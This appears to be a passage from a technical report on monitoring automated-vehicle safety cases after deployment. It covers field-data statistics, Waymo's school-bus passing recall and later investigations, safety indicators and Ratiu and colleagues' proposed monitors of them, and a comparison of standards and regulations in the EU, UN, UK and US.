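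Before looking at the results, the company should decide how much operating data it needs. If the robots used to enter on red once in 100 crossings, 299 crossings without an error show only that the rate is probably no higher than before. To support the safety case's limit of one in 10,000, the company still needs about 30,000 crossings without an error, which it can collect in stages, as in a first deployment. A quick return to full service gives an answer sooner but exposes more people if the remedy has failed.

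Fixing one assumption can also make another fail. A classifier that reports red whenever its confidence is low will rarely send a robot into traffic, but the robots will call for help more often, and the operators may no longer answer within ten seconds. The company should therefore check the indicators for related assumptions as well as for the one that failed.

### When the data show a larger margin than predicted

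Field data can also suggest that a system has more margin than the safety case claimed, and the operator may then want to extend its use. Suppose the safety case assumes that a robot leaves the road at least two seconds before the traffic gets a green light. In 10,000 crossings, every robot had at least five seconds to spare. By the zero-event bound, the share of crossings with less than five seconds to spare is probably no more than 3 in 10,000. The operator proposes to use crossings that take three seconds longer.

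The timing data support this, but longer crossings affect other assumptions. A robot that spends more time in the road is more likely to break down there. The larger margin may also have protected it from drivers who set off early. If the robots made all 10,000 crossings on dry, level roads, the data provide little evidence about a steep crossing in the rain.

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2022) propose estimating a vehicle's capabilities from field data, taking statistical confidence limits for the estimates, and deriving a safe driving policy from these limits. As data accumulate, the operator can expand the system's use in steps. A confidence limit works better here than an average because it gives a cautious estimate when there are few data.

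An extension needs stronger evidence than a restriction because a mistaken extension can injure people, while a mistaken restriction reduces service. An extension can also closely resemble practical drift. The operator of Denney and Pai's taxiing aircraft had a sensible reason for each safeguard it relaxed. Unlike drift, a justified extension requires the operator to revise the safety case before the change, set an indicator for the new limit, and be ready to return to the old limit if the indicator is breached.

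### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's trouble following this rule is unusually well documented because the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on its buses. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether each case is a violation (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). These records don't depend on what the Waymo cars perceive, but they cover only buses with cameras.

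Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. The new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus was still displaying its stop signals.

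Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. That month, a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 29 October, after cameras in Austin had recorded 12 illegal passings, the school district's lawyer wrote to Waymo demanding immediate action, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The next day, a Waymo safety committee decided to correct the fault without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received the correction between 5 and 17 November.

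The district wrote again on 20 November. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), its lawyers counted 19 passings since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, and the district concluded that the updates were not working. That conclusion was premature, because FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before the update had reached every car.

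The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Four days later, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But 19 passings without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to about 15% per passing, so the record alone is weak evidence that the passings were safe. Waymo also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers account for the vast majority of the thousands of violations in Austin. But human drivers also far outnumber Waymo's cars, so comparing the two requires counting how often each group meets a stopped bus.

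The best time to restrict service was between late October, when Waymo knew the cause, and 17 November, when the update was complete. The failures occurred near school buses, so Waymo could have avoided most of the risk by limiting service for a few hours on school days. By the time the district made its demand, every car had the update. Waymo had reason to expect it to work, but only a few days of operation could support that view.

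On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Between those dates, its chief safety officer said that Waymo would keep analysing its cars' performance and make any necessary fixes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The cars already had the new software, so the recall involved no further repair.

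#### After the fix

A district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that cars had kept passing buses illegally after the update and the recall. FOX 7 Austin reported 24 violations for the school year, five more than in November. If schools were open for about seven weeks between the two counts, the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced ten or eleven more violations. The chance of five or fewer at that rate is about 5%, so the fix probably helped, although changes in the number of cars or their routes could explain part of the drop.

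The best-documented case happened on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

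Two days later, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. On 25 March, another passed a bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added this case to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. When the investigation opened, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

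In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. Opening a review does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. The larger number of incidents after the fix is also hard to interpret, because that period lasted nearly a year, while the faulty software was in broad release for about two months before the fix. Comparing the two periods would require dividing the incidents in each by the number of encounters with stopped buses, a figure that NHTSA requested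 from Waymo in December 2025.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between then and November, the 95% upper limit on the citation rate there is about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. However, this estimate relies on Waymo's own statement, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

#### Which assumptions failed

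Waymo has documented how the August release interacted with the feature for priority vehicles. The recall report describes the software but not the safety case, so the failed assumption has to be inferred. The safety case probably assumed that the feature would remain safe around school buses after the prediction method changed. If so, the assumption held until the update.

This explanation doesn't cover every passing. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone recorded 19 passings by 14 November, so at least seven are not among the 12. The district's count also begins on 19 August, about a month before the release reached most of the fleet, so a second cause may have existed from the start. If so, the assumption that the August release explained the problem was also false, and correcting the release could only have solved part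 of it.

In the January case, the NTSB has documented the agent's wrong answer. The assumption, again inferred, is that a remote agent can reliably recognise an active school bus. It resembles the assumption made for the invented robot, that a remote operator judges the scene correctly. The November correction may have worked as intended that morning, because the car stopped and waited until the agent gave it the wrong information. Testing the software against stopped buses would not have revealed this weakness unless the test included the remote agents.

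### Field feedback on engineering practices

The August release also raises a question about how Waymo checks its updates, since the fault reached most of the fleet. In *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, Johansson and Koopman (2022) argue that field data should help answer such questions for the whole industry. Standards such as ISO 26262, which covers faults in the electronics of road vehicles, require engineering practices whose link to safety, they argue, needs to be stronger. Some practices may contribute little and could be dropped, while others may be missing.

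One proposal is to begin with a deployment that is already safe and then use field feedback to improve it continuously. Engineers should be able to trace the safety case to the practices behind it, and those practices to safety outcomes. After a failure, they could then correct both the system and, if needed, the practice that should have prevented the failure. In the school-bus case, Waymo would repair the software and also ask which practice should have caught the interaction between the two features. If Waymo had followed that practice correctly and still missed the fault, that would be evidence against relying on the practice. If other companies had the same experience, the standard should change.

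Collecting enough evidence that a review method works would be difficult. Suppose the method halves the share of releases with a serious fault from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 2,300 releases with the method and as many without it. Companies that use the method may also be more careful in other ways, so a lower fault rate might not be due to the method. The industry would have to pool its data and count faults that are more common than accidents, such as illegal manoeuvres.

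In *ADS Safety Assurance* (2021), Gyllenhammar, Bergenhem and Warg proposed criteria for a good assurance method and examined how existing methods contribute to them, so that methods could be combined to meet all the criteria. They want assurance to become more effective, efficient and flexible, and found a significant gap between research and practice. A company can use such criteria to choose a method before it has any field data. Johansson and Koopman's proposal could then be used to test whether methods that score well on the criteria also lead to fewer failures on the road.

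One objection to learning from deployment is that it exposes the public to risk without their consent. The children in Austin, for example, did not agree to help Waymo improve its software. Johansson and Koopman's answer is to require that the deployment be safe from the start, so that field feedback supplements the earlier safety work and doesn't replace it. This rules out releasing an unsafe product to see what goes wrong. But the developer's initial judgement of safety rests on the same assumptions that operation is supposed to test, and some of them will be false.

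Burton and McDermid likewise accept that some uncertainty remains at deployment, and propose criteria for deciding when to deploy and how to continue assurance afterwards. The objection is strongest when a company keeps exposing people to a fault it already knows about. The company can reduce that exposure by restricting operation early, even if it then loses some data on how often the fault occurs.

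## Checking that the monitoring itself works

A company can restrict operation early only if its monitoring detects the fault. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a dedicated team that works around the clock to review every manoeuvre in which a customer's car brings itself to a safe state because it cannot continue. The paper also reports that all field data on BMW's Personal Pilot L3 are within the expected norms. The design assumptions may well hold, but the data could also look normal if the indicators were unable to detect a false assumption.

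How much a quiet period should reassure anyone depends on how likely the indicators were to register a failure. Let g be the probability, before the period, that an assumption is false. Let q be the probability that a false assumption would cause a breach during the period, and a the probability of a false alarm. After a period without a breach, the probability that the assumption is false is

g × (1 − q) / [g × (1 − q) + (1 − g) × (1 − a)].

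Suppose g is 20% and a is 5%. A quiet period then lowers the probability to under 3% if q is 90%, but only to 19% if q is 10%.

Software that updates confidence automatically can count the absence of failures as success even when nothing was tested. In Herd and Heinemann's pseudocode, a video frame with no traffic cones in range counts as a success for the cone detector. Ten frames of empty road therefore give the same belief, 0.83, as ten frames in which the detector found every cone. Counting only frames with cones in range would avoid this.

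### A safety argument for the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues say that using indicators needs its own safety argument. Their top claim is that the company uses indicators to keep the safety case valid throughout the system's life. This claim has three branches: the indicators cover the safety case, staff collect and analyse breaches in time, and the responses are adequate. They then look for challenge claims against each branch, following Hawkins and Ryan Conmy.

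Coverage requires lagging indicators that capture every incident, loss and near miss of the whole system, leading indicators that give staff time to react, and indicators for every important part of the argument. Staff must also update the indicators when the safety case, the system or its surroundings change. Challenges to this branch start with two known gaps: an indicator can miss a failure of the claim it monitors, and some claims have no indicator. Nobody can guarantee beforehand that a leading indicator predicts harm, and perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient in an open and changing environment.

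A company therefore has to choose where to put its indicators. An indicator high in the argument, such as a count of robots entering a crossing on red, registers failures from many causes, including ones nobody listed, but only late. One lower down, such as the signal classifier's confidence, can warn earlier, but only of one kind of failure. It makes sense to cover all the high-level claims first, then add low-level indicators where the evidence is weakest or a failure could quickly lead to harm.

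The share of claims with an indicator is a poor measure of coverage, because the indicators may all track the wrong kind of harm. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, several major industrial accidents, especially those at Grangemouth in 2000 and Texas City in 2005, exposed a confusion between personal safety and process safety. A plant can have few slips and falls while the risk of an explosion grows.

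The branch on collection and analysis requires reliable recording and a search for both the root cause of every breach and trends across breaches. Staff may not find the cause quickly or precisely enough, and the data may have gaps or be too plentiful to sort through. Harm may also occur before the analysis is finished.

Finishing the analysis of one breach before the next occurs becomes harder as the fleet grows. Suppose an indicator records a breach every four weeks on average, at random times, and each analysis takes two weeks. The chance that another breach occurs before the analysis is complete is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. With ten times as many robots and ten times as many breaches, the chance is over 99%.

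Responses include revising the safety case and its indicators, changing the software or training data, and restricting operation, which can range from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet. Any of these may come too late or have too little effect, and the revised indicators may predict no better than the old ones.

### Eight monitors of the monitoring

Ratiu and colleagues propose eight monitors, called meta-SPIs, to collect evidence about these challenges. They number the monitors, but this section uses descriptive names, which are easier to follow.

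| Monitor | When it fires | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise harm | Harm occurs although no lower-level indicator registered a breach | The indicators give too little early warning |
| Missed warning | A high-level indicator registers a breach, but no lower-level one does | The company needs more low-level indicators |
| Backlog | A low-level indicator registers another breach before staff have analysed the last one | Staff cannot keep up, and the company needs immediate precautions |
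| Unknown cause | An analysis finds no conclusive cause | The system needs better diagnostics |
| Unexplained pattern | Low-level breaches continue, and neither correlations nor extra data explain them | The analysis is missing a change in the system or a weakness in the indicators |
| Failed response | The same indicator keeps registering breaches after the response | The response was ineffective |
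| Failed revision | Staff revise the low-level indicators, but high-level breaches still come as a surprise | The new indicators predict no better |
| Failed restriction | Breaches of the same or a higher-level indicator continue after the company restricts operation | The company needs tighter limits at once, and may have to ground the fleet |

A company could run all eight from a well-kept list of incidents, breaches, analyses and responses.

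### A worked incident log

Suppose the invented delivery robots make about 4,700 crossings a week, and the company checks three indicators every week:

- Entries on red (high-level), counted by comparing the robots' crossings with the city's signal times. The limit is two a week. At the safety case's maximum rate of one in 10,000 crossings, chance alone would exceed this limit in about 1% of weeks.
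- Low-confidence signal readings (low-level). The limit is 2% of readings.
- Late calls (low-level), meaning calls that wait longer than ten seconds for a remote operator. The limit is five a week.

| Week | What happens | Monitors that fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late calls exceed the limit, and an engineer starts an analysis | None |
| 2 | Late calls exceed the limit again before the analysis is complete | Backlog |
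| 3 | The engineer blames evening staffing, and the company adds an operator | None |
| 4 | Late calls exceed the limit again | Failed response |
| 5 | The engineer finds that many robots call at once when rain starts, and the company adds staff for wet days, which solves the problem. Robots enter on red four times, with no low-level breach | Missed warning |
| 6 | Engineers find no cause for the entries on red. The company closes the junctions involved at night and adds an indicator for disagreement between cameras | Unknown cause |
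| 7 | Robots enter on red three times at other junctions, and the new indicator registers nothing | Missed warning, failed response, failed revision, failed restriction |
| 8 | The city's feed of signal times fails, and the dashboard shows no entries on red | None |
| 9 | A robot enters on red, and a cyclist who swerves to avoid it breaks a wrist. No indicator registers a breach | Surprise harm |

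Every monitor fired except the one for unexplained patterns, which did not fire because the engineer eventually explained the late calls. Four monitors fired in week 7 for what was probably one problem, so the number of alarms does not reliably indicate the number of faults. By the end of that week the company had received eight alarms, the last of which required tightening the limits immediately. In week 8 the dashboard showed no new alarms because the data had stopped, and none of the eight monitors detected this.

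The result also depends on how the company defines its indicators. If it had measured late calls over the last 1,000 calls, which take 50 days to accumulate, late calls from before a successful fix could have kept the indicator over its limit for weeks. The monitor for failed responses should count only events that occur after the fix is complete. The Austin school district did not do this when it judged Waymo's update.

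### Weaknesses of the proposal

Of the eight monitors, the one for surprise harm can fire only after an injury or other loss, and the other seven only after at least a breach. If a false assumption has caused neither, the monitors won't reveal it, and nor will the indicators. High-level indicators that count harmless errors, such as running a red light when the road is empty, let the monitor for missed warnings fire before anyone is hurt.

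Ratiu and colleagues do not challenge the claim that the company collects breaches dependably, because they consider it less uncertain than the others. This seems too optimistic, given that Cruise's log recorded a frontal collision with a pedestrian as a side impact. A ninth monitor could fire when the company can match fewer than 95% of crossings with a signal time. It could also check for zero counts where events are expected. If the robots brake hard at random, twelve times a week on average, the chance of a week with none is e^(−12), or about six in a million, so a broken sensor or data feed is a much more likely explanation.

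An unrelated breach can also stop the monitor for surprise harm from raising an alert if its "no lower-level breach" condition applies to the whole safety case. With dozens of indicators, a false alarm somewhere is likely in most weeks. The company should therefore count only breaches of indicators related to the harm, and only those recent enough to serve as a warning.

The 2024 paper describes the work as an initial step, says the set of monitors is incomplete, and leaves validation to future work. In 2026, Herd and Heinemann suggest adapting the approach to numerical confidence but do not test the monitors. The case for the monitors therefore rests on the reasoning behind them. They need few resources to run, but a company needs other checks to learn how often its indicators would miss a failure.

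### Planted faults

Planting faults is the most direct way to estimate q, the probability that a failure causes a breach. The robot company could insert altered crossings into a copy of its log, without telling the analysts which crossings are altered, and measure how long somebody takes to respond. This tests the people as well as the software, and no robot has to enter a road on red. If the company plants 29 independent faults and the monitoring catches all of them, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the monitoring catches at least 90% of such faults.

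An experiment with runway detection shows why the last condition matters. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. These monitors reject individual images during operation, but the same kind of test applies to indicators. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the design limits. An image monitor compares properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and an internal monitor checks for unusual values inside the network.

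The experiment used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, first unaltered and then with corruptions such as noise, fog and blur added. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) had proposed the measures used: the errors a monitor catches, the errors that remain, and the loss from needless interventions. The table shows needless rejections as a share of all images.

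| Images | Network wrong | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: needless rejections | Internal monitor: errors caught | Internal monitor: needless rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 7% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | 68% | 12% | 11% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 18% | 6% | 9% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 13% | 16% | 11% |

On unaltered images, the image monitor and the internal monitor catch the same share of errors, but the internal monitor makes fewer than half as many needless rejections. Testing only with planted noise would make the image monitor look perfect and the internal monitor nearly useless. The image monitor's perfect score with noise means little, because it rejected almost every noisy image, whether the network was right or wrong. A company should therefore plant several kinds of fault and run the same monitoring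 on normal data to count false alarms.

On unaltered images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, but about three in four of their rejections were unnecessary. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are unsuitable for a safety-critical system because they reject too many good images.

Planted faults can also show whether a warning arrives in time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests with faulty mission commands near checkpoints and the edges of restricted zones, to see whether a monitor detects the problem while the vehicle can still recover. For a fleet's indicators, the equivalent measure is how long staff have to prevent harm after a breach.

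Planted faults can also test whether an analysis finds the right cause. In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) planted faults in the Apollo driving software and collected 1,206 recordings of the resulting accidents. Their automatic analysis correctly identified the causal events in 96% of accidents triggered by prediction errors and 86% of those triggered by planning errors. These are good results for specific, known faults, but an accident with several combined causes, like Cruise's, may be harder to explain.

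### Replaying known incidents

A company can run its current indicators on the records of an old incident to see whether they would have registered a breach beforehand. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) describes a similar system for simulation, which can check safety rules during a run or afterwards on recorded data. For the fourth Watchkeeper loss, an indicator with a limit of zero flights with both fault codes would have registered repeated breaches before the crash.

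That is easy to achieve, because anyone who knows how the aircraft crashed can write an indicator that would have warned of it. A fairer test uses incidents that did not influence the choice of indicators, such as later ones at other companies. The company should also replay ordinary weeks, since an indicator that registers a breach every week would register one before every accident too.

A replay can use only what the system recorded. It also cannot show how an intervention would have changed events, because the recorded road users do not react to it. Simulation can partly address this limitation. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes studies that run the same scenarios with and without a monitor and count the dangerous behaviour it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

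### Independent review

The people who chose the indicators are likely to miss the same failures again when they review their own choices. An outside reviewer can look for claims that have no indicator, try to describe an accident that the dashboard would not show, and choose which faults to plant to test the monitoring.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) describes systematic methods for evaluating vehicle safety cases as underdeveloped and proposes a three-stage method. Part of the method traces a safety case's argument to cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) describe a template with indicators for the company's safety management and culture as well as for the vehicle's behaviour. Comparing a safety case with a template can reveal a missing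 claim, but companies that use the same template will share its omissions.

Outside records are another independent check, but press coverage is a poor one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares media reports of autonomous vehicle incidents with the collision reports that companies file in California. The correlation is 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. A company therefore learns very little about whether its monitoring works from finding no news stories about its vehicles.

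### Comparing predictions with later outcomes

When a fleet enters service, every indicator should be within its limits, but Wagner and Carlan point out that there is too little data at that stage to be very confident that they all are. Both they and UL 4600 call for companies to keep comparing predictions based on leading indicators with what actually happens.

The link between an indicator and crashes can vary from place to place. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by drivers who used Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking had significantly higher crash rates, after adjustment for road type and other features, but the link was much stronger in Virginia. If the model uses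 natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with a 17% higher crash rate in Virginia and a 1.4% higher rate in California. An indicator calibrated in one state could therefore give badly wrong estimates of crash risk in the other.

The study compares braking data from September 2025 with crashes from earlier years, so it also does not test whether hard braking predicts later crashes. The link it found concerns lasting features of the roads, such as a dangerous merge. The drivers were human, and an automated vehicle may brake hard for different reasons.

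*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. There is no agreed danger threshold for times to collision between 1 and 2.5 seconds, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. A company can therefore use near misses to decide which junctions to investigate first, but should not convert them into an expected number of injuries without evidence from its own fleet.

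To test a ranking, the company has to write it down before the outcomes are known. Suppose it ranks 100 equally busy junctions by near misses in one quarter, and twelve independent collisions happen at those junctions in the next. If near misses did not predict collisions, the ten highest-ranked junctions would have 1.2 of the collisions on average, and the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. Five collisions there would therefore be strong evidence that the ranking predicts collisions.

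Successful prevention complicates this test. If the company closes or redesigns the ten worst junctions as soon as it ranks them, those junctions may have no collisions, and a good indicator will look useless. The company should record every such intervention and test the ranking mainly on junctions that it left unchanged.

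## What standards and regulators require after deployment

A company that tests its indicators against later outcomes can keep the results private unless a standard, contract or law requires otherwise. Most legal reporting duties start with harm, such as an injury or a deployed airbag. An assumption can prove false in operation long before that, so a company can file every crash report on time without ever checking the assumptions in its safety case.

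### Standards and guidance

UL 4600 contains the clearest requirement to test assumptions. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a company must use indicators to keep validating its safety case with fleet data, and must act when it finds a violation. The third edition dates from March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It was still the most recent edition in June 2026.

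The standard uses the word "item" instead of "system" because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes. A robotaxi company that buys its maps from a supplier therefore can't leave those maps out of its safety case. The standard doesn't cover how well a human driver supervises the vehicle, so it would not have covered the assumption that Uber's operator in Tempe watched the road. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The standard is also voluntary, and no regulator sees the results unless a law or permit requires the company to share them.

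*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, the standard on hazards caused by inadequate design, requires companies to define a field monitoring process for the operation phase. According to the contents list published by ISO (2022), the clause on this process covers topics to observe, a process for evaluating and resolving issues, and the documents to produce. The clause fits on three pages, so a company has to work out most of the detail itself.

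According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), engineers put an issue found in operation back through the standard's original process. They judge how severe the hazard is and whether people could control it. If either is in the lowest class, they can treat the risk as reasonable. Otherwise they look for the conditions that trigger the hazard, estimate its likelihood, compare the risk with the acceptance criteria and test the system again. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adds precautionary measures that the company prepares in advance and carries out when the fleet deviates from expected behaviour. ISO listed the standard as "to be revised" in October 2025, so the clause may change.

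The University of York's SACE guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, reached version 1.1 on 27 July 2026, four years after version 1. Most of the changes concern Stage 8, on verification, and include new names and descriptions for its documents and an updated argument pattern. The guidance still excludes operation from its scope, even though the top claim in its model argument is that the system is safe enough throughout its operational life. A company that follows only this guidance would therefore support that claim with work that ends when the system enters service.

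The revised stage is still useful for monitoring because it makes engineers write down assumptions and results they can later check in operation. In the verification plan, they have to justify the claim that the test environment resembles the real one, as well as any assumptions and simplifications in a formal model. The verification log records what they actually did, when, and what went wrong. An engineer who later finds a discrepancy in the field can use these records to see which test results depended on the failed assumption.

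### European type approval

In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must provide a "safety concept", which describes the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, and a supporting analysis. The authority spot-checks whether the argument is understandable and logical. This comes close to a safety case, although the regulation does not use that term.

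After approval, the manufacturer has three deadlines:

- Without delay: collisions, with the automated system engaged, that cause an injury needing medical assistance, an airbag deployment, or damage above a threshold that the regulation does not specify.
- Within one month: certain problems that need a remedy, such as driving outside the operational design domain or failing to come to a safe stop when necessary.
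- Every year: these events and a longer list that includes user errors, maintenance problems and tampering, expressed as rates per hour or kilometre.

The yearly report must also show "no inconsistencies" with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on the market. This is a rare legal duty to compare field data with earlier predictions. But it concerns performance, which can look normal even when an assumption is false. If the safety case assumes that other drivers will give way and they often don't, the collision rate may still match the prediction because the vehicle brakes in time.

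The comparison is weak for rare harm. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 30,000 miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 6.7 per 100 million miles, about six times the American rate that RAND used. The manufacturer could truthfully report no inconsistencies without knowing whether its vehicles' death rate was higher than the American one.

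The regulation also requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, which is the set of processes, training and tools it uses to manage safety. The manufacturer has to show that this system can collect data from operation and deal with safety gaps after registration, and that it undergoes regular independent internal audits, for example every two years. The authority certifies the system for up to three years. If the authority finds major failings that the manufacturer does not immediately correct, it has to withdraw the certificate and may then also withdraw the vehicle's approval.

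The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the reporting duties. It adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres an hour, and prepares for approval of such cars in unlimited numbers. The operating manual must now include a process for assessing planned changes to the place where the system operates. A car park owner who wants to move a ramp would have to go through this process first, which would check an assumption before the change made it false. Unplanned changes, such as a failed light, still need monitoring.

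The small-series limit resembles the first phase of the two-phase approval that McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed. In their proposal, field data from limited operation would justify the second phase. To justify lifting the limit for valet parking, however, the Commission cites technological and regulatory progress but no results from monitored operation.

### The UN regulation

Many countries outside the EU also base their vehicle approvals on UN regulations. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for rules on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes their approach as a safety case combined with a safety management system.

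The regulation has been voted on but is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object, so a company operating in December 2026 can't yet hold an approval under it.

Countries such as the United States, which do not use UN approvals, can adopt a parallel Global Technical Regulation through their own laws. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation requires a safety management system, testing (in simulation, on tracks and on roads), a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after deployment.

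Much of the detail is still undecided. A May 2026 list of future work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes safety case requirements, in-service monitoring, system updates and thresholds. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October the European Commission proposed amendments on safety management and in-service reporting, including an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would be relevant to a fault like Waymo's school-bus error, which one software release spread to most of its cars.

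### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The government must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, which is the benchmark Waymo uses for its cars. The Act also requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, assess it against these principles and publish a report every year.

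That duty falls on the government. Regulations made under the Act will largely determine what companies must submit and report. In their 2022 report, which led to the Act, the Law Commissions recommended that applicants submit a safety case. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Regulators will be able to demand information, fine a company, order it to correct a problem, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

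The United States has no federal approval process for automated vehicles and no general federal requirement for a safety case. Its main reporting rule is a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report a serious crash, up from one. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

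The order requires crash reports, but they don't have to state whether a crash contradicted a design-time assumption. Separately, a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and recall them. NHTSA can also open its own investigation, demand documents and order a recall. American regulators therefore have strong powers once they know about a problem, but they may not learn about it from the crash reports.

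The table compares these regimes. "Assumptions" means those in the safety case or its equivalent.

| Regime | Safety case required? | Events reported, and how fast | Data compared with assumptions? | Who sees the result | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, third edition | Yes, to conform | None to a regulator | Yes, through indicators tied to claims | The company and its assessors | Nothing, unless a law or permit adopts the standard |
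| ISO 21448:2022 | A safety argument | None to a regulator | Partly, through field monitoring for design inadequacies | The company and its assessors | Nothing, unless a law or permit adopts the standard |
| SACE 1.1 | Yes | None; it covers only work before deployment | No | The company and its reviewers | Nothing, unless a law or permit adopts the guidance |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended | A "safety concept" and analysis | Serious collisions without delay; some problems within a month; a longer list yearly | Partly: yearly comparison with the performance assessed before approval | Authorities and the Commission | Demand data; withdraw the certificate or approval |
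| UN draft regulation | Yes | Monitoring and reporting after deployment; practical details still under discussion | Depends on how authorities apply the monitoring rules | Approval authorities | Withdraw approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | The government compares general performance with its safety principles | The government; the public through a yearly report | Demand information, fine, order corrections, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
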